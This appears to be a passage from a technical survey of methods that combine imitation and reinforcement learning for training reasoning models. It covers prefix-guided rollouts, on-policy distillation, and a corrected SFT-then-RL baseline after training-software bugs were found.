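Although the human solutions were useful as hints, SFT on the full solutions left the model worse than it started on both competitions. Qu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in these solutions was too different from the model's own. Many passes over the solutions led to memorisation and little variety, while stopping early left the model unable to write reliably in either style. Reinforcement learning after the early-stopped SFT brought almost no gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY, but could not get it to train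 stably with human solutions.

### Why guided practice helps without guidance

POPE improves the model's attempts without a prefix, even though it never trains the model to write the prefix. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that the model can reach the answer fairly reliably from certain positions. The prefix puts the model in one of these positions, where it practises finishing the solution. Without the prefix, the model then only has to reach such a position by itself.

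Even that would be unlikely if the model had to reproduce the human author's text. But reasoning models often restate a problem, check earlier steps and go back to try something else. During a guided attempt, the model may rework part of the hint in its own words, and so practise on text it could also have written without the hint. In Countdown, for example, it might check the revealed step by writing "5 × 13 is 65, which is close to 72".

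To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues instructed the model instead to use the partial solution silently and continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. If the skill carries over because the model reworks the hint, this change should help guided attempts but hurt unguided ones. As predicted, the model solved more problems with guidance than under the original instruction, but its pass@32 without guidance was lower.

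They also compared the model's unguided solutions to one of the problems. After training with the original instruction, its solution used several ideas from the guided attempts. After training with the new instruction, its solution took a different and shallower approach. The experiment supports the explanation, although the new instruction also changed the form of the output. A model that has practised starting in the middle of a solution may be less prepared to start at the beginning, whether or not it has reworked the hint.

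### PrefixRL: hints from the model's own rare successes

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes hints from the model itself rather than from people. Its method, PrefixRL, samples attempts at a hard problem until one succeeds, then uses the opening parts of that solution as prefixes for new attempts. If the model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts on average, ordinary training with eight rollouts per group would produce a success in about one group in 250, and that success would affect only a few updates. PrefixRL keeps the successful attempt and reuses it throughout training.

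The experiments used 1,000 mathematics problems that the main model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on reasoning examples, had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Setlur and colleagues cut each successful solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals. As in POPE, they did not update the model on the prefix tokens.

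PrefixRL matched the accuracy of SFT-then-RL on the original training problems with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. At equal computation, its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's pass@1 on the 2025 AIME rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes written by Qwen helped Llama about as much as Llama's own.

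Long prefixes help because a solution often depends on one key idea. On several problems, the model's accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix included that idea, such as a particular lemma. A prefix that stops just before it may therefore provide almost no help.

Setlur and colleagues also prove two results about the method. The first is that adding prefixed problems does not change which policy is best for the original problems, because a policy that solves every original problem perfectly can also finish from each prefix. The proof assumes that all prefixes come from correct solutions and that the model can represent a policy that writes those solutions. Human solutions may not meet the second condition.

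The second result is a worst-case comparison for solutions of $H$ tokens. After $T$ updates with $N$ rollouts each, there is a problem on which the expected reward with prefixes exceeds the reward without them by at least

$$1 - TN e^{-H}$$

For $H = 50$ and a billion rollouts, this is almost exactly 1. The prefixes let the model learn the right choices from last to first, as in the Countdown example, while ordinary training has to find the whole solution at once.

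### What carries over from the prefixed problems

Training only on prefixed problems also improved PrefixRL's results on the original problems, an effect Setlur and colleagues call back-generalization. Accuracy rose first with prefixes about as long as those used in training, then with shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy without a prefix improved much more slowly, and the gain became measurable only after longer training, for example 800 steps.

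The model can learn a different strategy from the one in the prefix. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using Dirichlet's theorem grew from under 2%. The model's solutions without a prefix changed in the same way.

Setlur and colleagues conclude that reaching familiar positions cannot fully explain why skills carry over. On another problem, over 90% of the prefixes lacked the keyword for a strategy, yet use of that strategy rose and fell together in prefixed and unprefixed solutions. They suggest that training changes internal representations that both kinds of solution share. This is compatible with the explanation for POPE, since reworking a hint is one way both kinds of solution can use the same representations.

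An experiment with three very hard problems suggests when such sharing helps. The model trained on one problem with a related problem and its solution in the prompt. Afterwards, its pass@4 was 63% on the problem it had practised and 60% on the one in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the first problem alone reached only 18% on it. Adding an unrelated problem to the prompt instead made little difference.

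The evidence on how skills carry over covers only a few problems, and the two papers share a lead author, Amrith Setlur. The accuracy results come from many more problems and from two model families.

### Prefix-RFT: rewarding the prefix too

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about imitation. In its method, Prefix-RFT, one rollout in each group starts with a prefix from a DeepSeek-R1 demonstration, and the model writes the rest. Every token in that rollout, including those in the prefix, gets the same advantage. If the combined solution scores above the group's average, training therefore makes the prefix more likely.

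Huang and colleagues update the model on only the 20% of prefix tokens where it is most uncertain. Without this limit, the prefix can dominate training because so many of its tokens are unfamiliar to the model. When they included 80% of the tokens, the model soon copied the length of the demonstrations. Choosing 20% at random delayed this copying but did not prevent it. The prefixes also get shorter on average during training, as in UFT.

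Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.8% on the six mathematics benchmarks used for LUFFY when trained with Prefix-RFT, 48.2% with SFT-then-RL and 45.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 2,048 attempts per problem, the Prefix-RFT model also solved two more problems than the base model on each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

The method needs few demonstrations. For the 1.5B version of the model, cutting the demonstrations from about 45,000 to 450 lowered the average only from 41.1% to 37.6%, still well above the 30.0% from ordinary reinforcement learning. Demonstrations by a 1.5B model worked nearly as well (39.8%) as those by a 32B model (40.6%).

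When Huang and colleagues used the prefixes only as guidance, without updating the model on the prefix tokens, performance fell to about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict the results of POPE and PrefixRL. Guidance alone also helped in the TRAPO experiments in the previous section.

The difference may come from how much the prefix leaves for the model to do. With a prefix, the 7B model in the Prefix-RFT experiments solved nearly every problem after 100 steps, so it had little left to learn from the continuations. POPE uses short prefixes for problems that stay hard even with help. The grouping also matters, because Prefix-RFT compares one guided attempt with unguided ones, and a continuation can get a large advantage just from having had help. POPE and PrefixRL compare guided attempts with others from the same prefix, so the advantages better reflect the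 quality of the continuations.

### MOER: falling back on the full demonstration

If the prefix is rewarded along with the continuation, a correct prefix is penalized when the model fails to finish the solution. In Countdown, for example, the model might receive the correct step 5 × 13 = 65, continue with 65 − 7 = 58, and miss the target. The low reward then applies to both steps. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with rollback, which replaces a failed continuation with the complete demonstration.

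Suppose a group has seven unguided rollouts and one guided one, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. The guided solution then gets these advantages:

| Unguided successes | Guided attempt succeeds | Guided attempt fails, no rollback | Guided attempt fails, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 0.125 |

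Rollback never penalizes a correct prefix, and the model still learns something from a problem on which all eight attempts fail. On such problems MOER includes the full demonstration, as LUFFY always does.

MOER starts with the demonstration's full reasoning and shortens it to 10% during training. It also imitates the model's own successful continuations, using TRAPO's loss, which limits updates for rare tokens. Zhong and colleagues argue that these continuations count as off-policy even though the model wrote them, because they begin from a position the model would rarely reach by itself and rollback keeps only those that succeeded. Treating them as ordinary rollouts made outputs grow too long late in training.

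Rollback had the larger effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.1% on the six mathematics benchmarks with the full method. Removing rollback lowered the average to 46.2%, and training eventually collapsed. On three tests of general reasoning, MOER averaged 59.0%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.8% for SFT-then-RL.

In mathematics, MOER beat SFT-then-RL by only 0.9 points. When Zhong and colleagues reran Prefix-RFT, they got 44.3%, not the 51.8% that Huang and colleagues had reported. That 7.5-point gap between two runs of the same method is much larger than the differences between most of the methods, so the scores cannot be used to rank them. The two papers also report identical scores for SFT-then-RL on every benchmark, so they do not provide separate checks of it.

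### ActGuide-RL: action plans for agents

An agent that searches the web may need many steps to find an answer. Records of people doing such tasks usually show what they did but not why. In *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these records as hints. Their method, ActGuide-RL, puts a list of actions, such as searches and page visits, into the prompt as a plan. The agent must still do its own reasoning and choose its own actions.

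The agent first attempts each task without a plan. The trainer looks for a plan only if the whole group of attempts fails. It then uses binary search to find the shortest plan that leads to a success, starting with half of the recorded actions and trying fewer if the agent succeeds or more if it fails. For a list of 16 actions, this takes about four or five extra groups of attempts. The search assumes that a longer plan never makes success less likely.

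POPE trains the model on guided attempts with the guidance still in the prompt. ActGuide-RL instead trains the agent to produce the same text without the plan. Let $g$ be the plan and $z_t$ a token that the agent wrote while following it. The weight for that token is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_t \mid x, g, z_{<t})}$$

The weight is the probability of the agent's output without the plan divided by its probability with the plan. If the agent would write a search query with probability 0.9 when it has the plan but 0.01 without it, the weight is only about 0.01, so the update is weak. This is one reason to keep plans short. Ji and colleagues also found that the total mismatch over an attempt varied more as the plan grew longer, which makes the updates noisier.

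They tested the method on four sets of search tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| SFT-then-RL | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 |

ActGuide-RL did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither ActGuide-RL nor SFT-then-RL was better on all four tests. The SFT stage used only a limited set of demonstrations from a larger search agent, and Ji and colleagues did not intend it as the strongest possible version. SFT also lowered scores on tests unrelated to search. On the science test GPQA, the model scored 36.9% after ActGuide-RL and 29.9% after SFT-then-RL.

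The agent's score on WebWalkerQA fell from 39.9% to 23.8% when it received plans even for tasks it could already solve. Adding 10% of irrelevant actions to the records hardly changed the overall results, but adding 20% lowered the GAIA score to 29.1%.

### When hints are not enough

A model can become dependent on hints. POPE's changed instruction improved guided attempts but worsened unguided ones, and in PrefixRL very long prefixes took much longer to help on the original problems. ActGuide-RL scored 22.3% on GAIA, below ordinary reinforcement learning, without the weights that transfer guided behaviour to the unguided prompt. High rewards on guided attempts are therefore a poor measure of progress. For example, a prefix that ends with "72 ÷ 3 =" almost guarantees a reward in Countdown, but the model practises only the final division.

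All these methods also need at least part of a solution. Human solutions exist for many competition problems, and some agent tasks come with a list of correct actions because their designers chose the actions first and built the task around them. PrefixRL can work without outside solutions if the model occasionally succeeds. But at a success rate of one in a million, finding a single solution would take about a million attempts, the same number that the theory of coverage predicts for learning without hints.

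A good hint may not help a model that lacks the necessary knowledge. For example, a model may be unable to continue from a prefix that applies a theorem it has never learned. Qu and colleagues expect that such problems will require training on the solution itself, but they leave open how to do this without the memorisation and loss of variety they saw with SFT.

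## Teacher feedback on the model's own attempts

Prefix guidance gives the model the start of a correct solution, and the model writes the rest. A teacher, usually a stronger model, can also help after the model has made a mistake. The model in training, called the student, writes its own solution, and the teacher computes the probability of each token. The student trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, and gets a correction at every token, as in SFT.

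### How mistakes compound

During SFT, the model always continues from correct text, which hides how much damage a mistake can do later (the exposure bias described earlier). Suppose a model has to repeat one of two symbols by copying the previous symbol, and gets each copy wrong with probability 0.1%. During SFT the previous symbol is always right, so the model averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 symbols. When it continues from its own text, one mistake makes every later symbol wrong until a second mistake reverses the first. The model then gets about 4.7 of 100 symbols wrong on average, and about 284 of 1,000, according to a formula in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

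Ross and Bagnell had already proved a general limit. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate on the expert's own path, $T$ the number of steps and $C$ the expected number of mistakes. Then

$$C(\text{student}) \leq C(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The model can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each, and that mistake can lead to mistakes on up to $T$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $\epsilon T^2$, and on some problems it does grow with the square of the length.

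Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to avoid this. The learner first imitates ordinary demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would take. DAgger adds these labels to the data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats. If a learner writes 5 × 13 = 55 in Countdown, the expert shows how to continue from that line.

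The new bound replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors in situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length $T$, but if a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

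### What later theory revised

The quadratic bound starts from a given error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyzes the number of demonstrations the learner needs. It shows that with the SFT loss, this number need not grow with sequence length if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the model can represent the expert, and the model uses the same parameters at every position.

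A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert always gives the same output for a prompt, and the learner chooses from $M$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Take a candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a share $\delta$ of outputs. The chance that it still matches all $n$ demonstrations is $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\delta n}$. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most $M e^{-\delta n}$, which falls to 1% once

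$$\delta = \frac{\ln(100M)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the demonstration's length, because a longer demonstration gives more chances to rule out a bad candidate policy, which offsets the additional chances to make a mistake. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the surviving policy loses at most $\delta$ in expected reward.

Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert questions during training cannot improve on this in the worst case without further assumptions. Teacher feedback often works better in practice, however, and one explanation is that small students cannot represent their teachers. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this on Countdown and mathematics in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They trained a model with GRPO, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same starting model. SFT on the teacher's outputs matched the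 teacher, and feedback on the student's own attempts improved neither accuracy nor training speed. When the demonstrations came from other sources, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, SFT fell well short of the teacher.

The experiment does not fully separate two explanations. The student can represent a teacher trained from its own starting model, but that teacher also writes in a familiar style, which helped SFT in the experiments by Hou and colleagues. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports the first explanation. In its control tasks, it attributes compounding errors more to limits on what the student can represent than to a shortage of demonstrations.

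*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) instead attributes the problem to noise in the teacher. In the paper's model, the teacher follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step. The number of fixed demonstrations a student needs to learn the good policy can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. With 1% noise and 1,000 tokens, that factor is about 23,000, because only about one demonstration in 23,000 contains no random action. If the student writes the text and the teacher only advises, the teacher's random actions never enter the text, and the amount of data needed grows polynomially with length.

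The main results assume that the student is given the kind and amount of noise in the teacher. In the experiments, a distillation method based on the theory did much better than SFT when the teacher was noisy and about as well when it was not. But the noise was severe. On the GSM8K word problems, Sriraman and colleagues sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 4, which makes its probabilities far flatter than in normal use.

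### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. On-policy distillation does this on text the student wrote. In GKD, a version Agarwal and colleagues developed in 2023, the trainer can vary how much of the text comes from the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the motivation for on-policy distillation back to DAgger.

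The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_T$, summed over the student's rollout:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

"Reverse" means that the average runs over the student's choices. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described a simple way to train with this objective. The student samples rollouts, and the teacher reads each one in a single pass and returns its probability for every token. The advantage of a token is then

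$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the student's tokens before position $t$. An ordinary reinforcement learning update does the rest. The advantage is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Unlike in GRPO, each token has its own advantage.

Take the Countdown student that has just written an opening bracket, and suppose a teacher strongly prefers 5. The last row gives the average change in the logits over many samples, for a step size of 1:

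| | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Advantage if sampled | −2.48 | +2.08 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Average change | −0.60 | +0.36 | +0.16 | +0.08 |

This calculation doesn't use a verifier. If all eight rollouts choose 3 and fail, GRPO gets no learning signal, but here each rollout gets a strong penalty at the token where it went wrong. Penalizing 3 alone still raises the probability of 7 more than that of 5, as in GRPO. Token 5 gains more than 7 only because some samples contain it. A trainer with access to the teacher's full probabilities can compute the average in the last row directly, without waiting for a sample that contains 5.

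Even that average depends on what the student already writes. If the student's probability for 5 were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the logit for 5 would change by only about 0.001. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices, would raise that logit by about 0.8, the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with SFT on teacher outputs, which can make new tokens likely, and then uses reverse KL to choose among them. Reverse-KL distillation also suffers from poor coverage, but of single tokens rather than whole correct solutions.

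In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

### Cost and accuracy

The developers of Qwen3 compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning for their 8-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these figures, in which both methods start after SFT on teacher outputs:

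| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher outputs | 55.0% | 55.6% | Unreported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Song and Zheng point out that the hours don't include those spent building the stronger teacher. The comparison therefore favours distillation most clearly for developers who already have such a teacher.

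Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on the same AIME problems, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating the SFT curve suggested that SFT alone would need about two million prompts to reach 70%, at 9 to 30 times the computation. The lower figure applies if the teacher's demonstrations already exist, and the higher one includes generating them.

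A second experiment separates finding a solution method from copying it. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach the original model. The student matched this teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Part of the reduction came from shorter rollouts, since a teacher can score an unfinished solution. The student also only had to learn the method that reinforcement learning had already found.

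Several open-weight models of 2026 use this division of labour with several teachers. Developers train specialists for mathematics, code and other areas, then distil them into one student. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a routing rule sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject. According to Song and Zheng, DeepSeek-V4 combines more than ten specialists and compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses its own earlier checkpoints as teachers to restore skills that later training had weakened. In one controlled comparison that Song and Zheng review, combining the specialists took less than a fifth of the resources used for the reinforcement learning that produced them.

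### Where the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher's feedback is most reliable on text the teacher might have written. Once a student has mistakenly written 5 × 13 = 55 and built ten more lines on it, the teacher may assign a high probability to 55 + 7 = 62. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes this as supervision that gets worse further into the student's text. Song and Zheng cite experiments in which a fixed teacher became worse at finishing mathematical solutions as the student-written opening grew longer. Possible remedies are to stop rollouts early or to train the teacher to recover from the student's mistakes.

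*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for successful distillation: the teacher and student should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher should have abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. A model with a higher test score is therefore not necessarily a better teacher.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the teacher's judgement. In an experiment by Ding and Zhang that Song and Zheng review, training on only the least likely fifth of the student's tokens worked as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. Replacing the teacher's advantages on those tokens with one fixed penalty worked about equally well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from suppressing unlikely tokens, which doesn't require a teacher. Such suppression does not explain how students acquire a teacher's specific knowledge.

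Finally, imitation can only bring the student up to the teacher's level. The reverse KL divergence is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so on a problem that the teacher solves half the time, a perfect copy also succeeds half the time. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) had already addressed this limit with much older models in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*. Their student first learned which tokens led to a high reward when a guide model finished the text. It then finished texts itself and learned from its own rewards. With GPT-3 as the guide, a GPT-2 student outscored GPT-3 at writing positive film reviews.

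### Rewards for similar steps

Supervised Reinforcement Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, uses a recorded expert solution instead of a live teacher. It rewards each step by its similarity to the expert's corresponding step. Even if eight attempts all fail, some of their steps may resemble the expert's more than others, so the rewards differ and GRPO's advantages are not all zero.

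Similarity to an expert's step is an imperfect measure of correctness. Suppose the expert writes 5 × 13 = 65. Counting spaces, the wrong step 5 × 13 = 55 shares ten of eleven characters in the same order, while the correct step 13 × 5 = 65 shares only eight. A reward based on matching characters would score the wrong step higher. Comparing the mathematical content avoids this problem. Song and Zheng describe SPEAR, a method that rewards an attempt for passing the same symbolic milestones as the expert in the same order. They caution that matching milestones does not show that the reasoning is valid.

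### The model as its own teacher

A suitable teacher may not exist, especially for the strongest models. In self-distillation, a copy of the student acts as the teacher because it is given information the student lacks, such as the solution or feedback on the attempt. The teacher recomputes the probabilities of the tokens the student already wrote instead of writing a new answer, and the student learns to match those probabilities without the extra information.

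Suppose the student writes (5 × 13 − 7) ÷ 3 and a program reports that the result is 19.3 instead of 24. With this feedback in its prompt, the copy might lower the probability of the minus sign from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives that token an advantage of −1.6. The probabilities of the tokens before it would hardly change, so those tokens would get almost no penalty, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would penalise every token equally.

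Song and Zheng compare several versions from 2026. OPSD gives the teacher a reference solution, SDFT gives it a demonstration, and SDPO gives it feedback such as a failed software test or another attempt that succeeded. Models trained with SDFT learned new science material better than those trained with SFT and forgot less. The smallest model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, because a model that cannot use a demonstration in its prompt cannot teach itself much.

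Giving the teacher more information does not always help, because the teacher may then favour steps that the student has no basis for choosing. In experiments with OPSD-style training described in the survey, teachers that saw the solution assigned similar losses to correct and incorrect attempts. Training on incorrect attempts alone could shorten the reasoning but lower accuracy. In another experiment, replacing the solution shown to the teacher with an unrelated worked example often produced the largest improvement. So far, there is stronger evidence that self-distillation makes existing reasoning more concise than that it corrects wrong reasoning.

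### Adding outcome rewards

Outcome rewards can correct the training signal when the teacher rates a wrong answer highly, and they can let the student outperform the teacher. The simplest combination adds the reward and distillation terms, which gives the KL-penalised objective from earlier, with the teacher as the reference model and a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. If the penalty covers whole outputs and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best policy has an 88% chance of solving a problem that the teacher solves 50% of the time, but only about a seven-in-a-million chance if the teacher solves it once in a million attempts.

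In practice, adding the terms has worked less well than this suggests. *Residual Advantage* (2026) compares several combinations on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with these average results in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy over 8 attempts | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 25.67 | 39.44 |
| Rewards and distillation in one loss | 26.14 | 39.94 |
| Distillation, then rewards | 28.39 | 43.61 |
| Residual Advantage with rewards | 29.25 | 45.20 |

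Distillation followed by rewards also beat distillation alone. The method in the last row gives each token credit for the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities and combines this with credit for the outcome. It used the same number of student responses as the two-stage run. Its lead in accuracy held across all training seeds, but the pass@8 results overlapped.

*Sequential Beats Joint*, a 2026 paper that Song and Zheng discuss, also found that distillation followed by GRPO did better than joint training on logic tasks, but had a smaller advantage or none in mathematics. Its experiments suggest that learning the teacher's behaviour and optimising the reward interfere with each other when done at the same time.

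The distillation method that scores best at first is not always the best preparation for reinforcement learning. In *RL Starts before RL*, reverse KL led before reinforcement learning, but forward KL led on 14 of 20 tasks afterward. Distilling before reinforcement learning brought a small gain at first and a larger one later, though the comparison did not account for the extra training.

Other methods use both signals, filtering the teacher's scores by the outcome. OPDVR keeps a teacher's score only if it encourages a token in a correct rollout or discourages one in an incorrect rollout. Reversing that rule while discarding a similar number of scores gave worse results, so the benefit did not come merely from using fewer scores.

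A correct rollout still does not show which of the teacher's suggestions the student can use. The teacher might suggest a substitution that only the teacher can complete. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore weights a suggested token by the reward the student can expect if it takes the token and continues alone, compared with its usual reward at that point. Measuring this directly would require new continuations for every suggestion, so the method estimates it from the student's existing rollouts. When none of those rollouts succeeds, their outcomes cannot show which suggestions are useful, and only the teacher's probabilities still provide a signal.

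## Whether combined training earns more reward than either method alone

Most of the methods described so far beat their baselines in the papers that introduced them, but the significance of such a result depends on the baseline. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning can beat SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, or both. Determining whether mixing the two in one stage is better than using them one after the other requires a comparison with a well-trained SFT-then-RL model.

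### Training reward, accuracy and compute

Studies also measure success in different ways. Training reward is the model's average score on the training problems. Pass@1 on new problems shows whether the skill carries over, and pass@k shows how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally. Compute matters too, because a method can score higher just by training for longer.

A higher training reward does not guarantee a better model. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with images, models trained with GRPO alone ended with higher training rewards than models given SFT before GRPO, but their accuracy on new problems was about the same or lower. Yu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which the SFT stage seemed to reduce.

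### The gains that mixed-policy papers reported

Several groups tested mixed-policy training on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same 46,000 mathematics problems and solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They reported averages over six mathematics benchmarks of 50.1% for LUFFY, 51.8% for Prefix-RFT, 52.7% for HPT and 53.2% for SRFT. They usually compared these with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2% for SFT-then-RL. Mixing the two methods therefore seemed to score about two to five points higher than using them in sequence.

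These comparisons are not fully independent. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY, and the MOER paper by Zhong and colleagues contains the same SFT-then-RL scores. A mistake in the original runs would therefore affect several papers.

### Two bugs that weakened the SFT baselines

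Limozin and colleagues found two such mistakes, both in open-source training software. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A batch of demonstrations often doesn't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches. It calculates a gradient for each, adds the gradients up and updates the parameters once. To free more memory, it can run the optimizer, which performs the update, on the computer's main processor, but it then has to copy the gradients there.

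Because of a bug introduced in September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the gradient of the first micro-batch and gave no warning. If a trainer split a batch of 64 demonstrations into eight parts, 56 of the demonstrations had no effect on the update.

The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training program that uses DeepSpeed. SFT should give equal weight to every response token in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 1,000 response tokens with an average loss of 0.5, and another has 100 with an average loss of 2. The correct average is 0.64, but OpenRLHF's method gives 1.25 because each token in the smaller micro-batch counts ten times as much as one in the larger.

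Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each combination of fixes, three times each. These are the average scores over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro:

| SFT software | Average, % |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug caused most of the drop in SFT scores. The corrected version also matches verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the fixes are unlikely to have introduced a new advantage. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores of the SFT models they were compared with.

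SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. Its SFT stage used a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3% on the same six tests with SRFT's settings and 53.8% with LUFFY's. SRFT scored 55.9%, so its lead over SFT alone shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The bugs account for a little over half of the ten-point gap between the old and new baselines. On the five mathematics benchmarks that both papers report, the SFT model that Zhong and colleagues list averages 44.7%. The version that Limozin and colleagues trained averages 49.3% with both bugs and 54.8% with them corrected. The rest of the gap must come from other differences in training or testing.

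### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then continued from the corrected SFT models with 500 steps of GRPO. For Qwen, the table gives the scores that the developers of each mixed-policy method published, except for ReLIFT, which Limozin and colleagues reran because the published results lack one benchmark. The general tests are ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and general knowledge:

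| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, general | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT-then-RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

In mathematics, SFT-then-RL beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. It also beat SFT alone by 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama. On Llama, even SFT alone beat every mixed-policy method.

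Limozin and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on its own. Its 45.5% score in the earlier papers suggests that it would have scored far below the methods they did test on Qwen, though the earlier papers used a different training setup.

SRFT kept its lead on the general tests, with 62.5% against 59.9%. SFT alone did worst on these tests. It scored 24.6% on GPQA, about the same as random guessing among four options, and reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6%. In the MOER comparison, SFT-then-RL had done badly on the same three tests, which Zhong and colleagues blamed on overfitting during SFT. The corrected pipeline scored 15 points higher, slightly above MOER.

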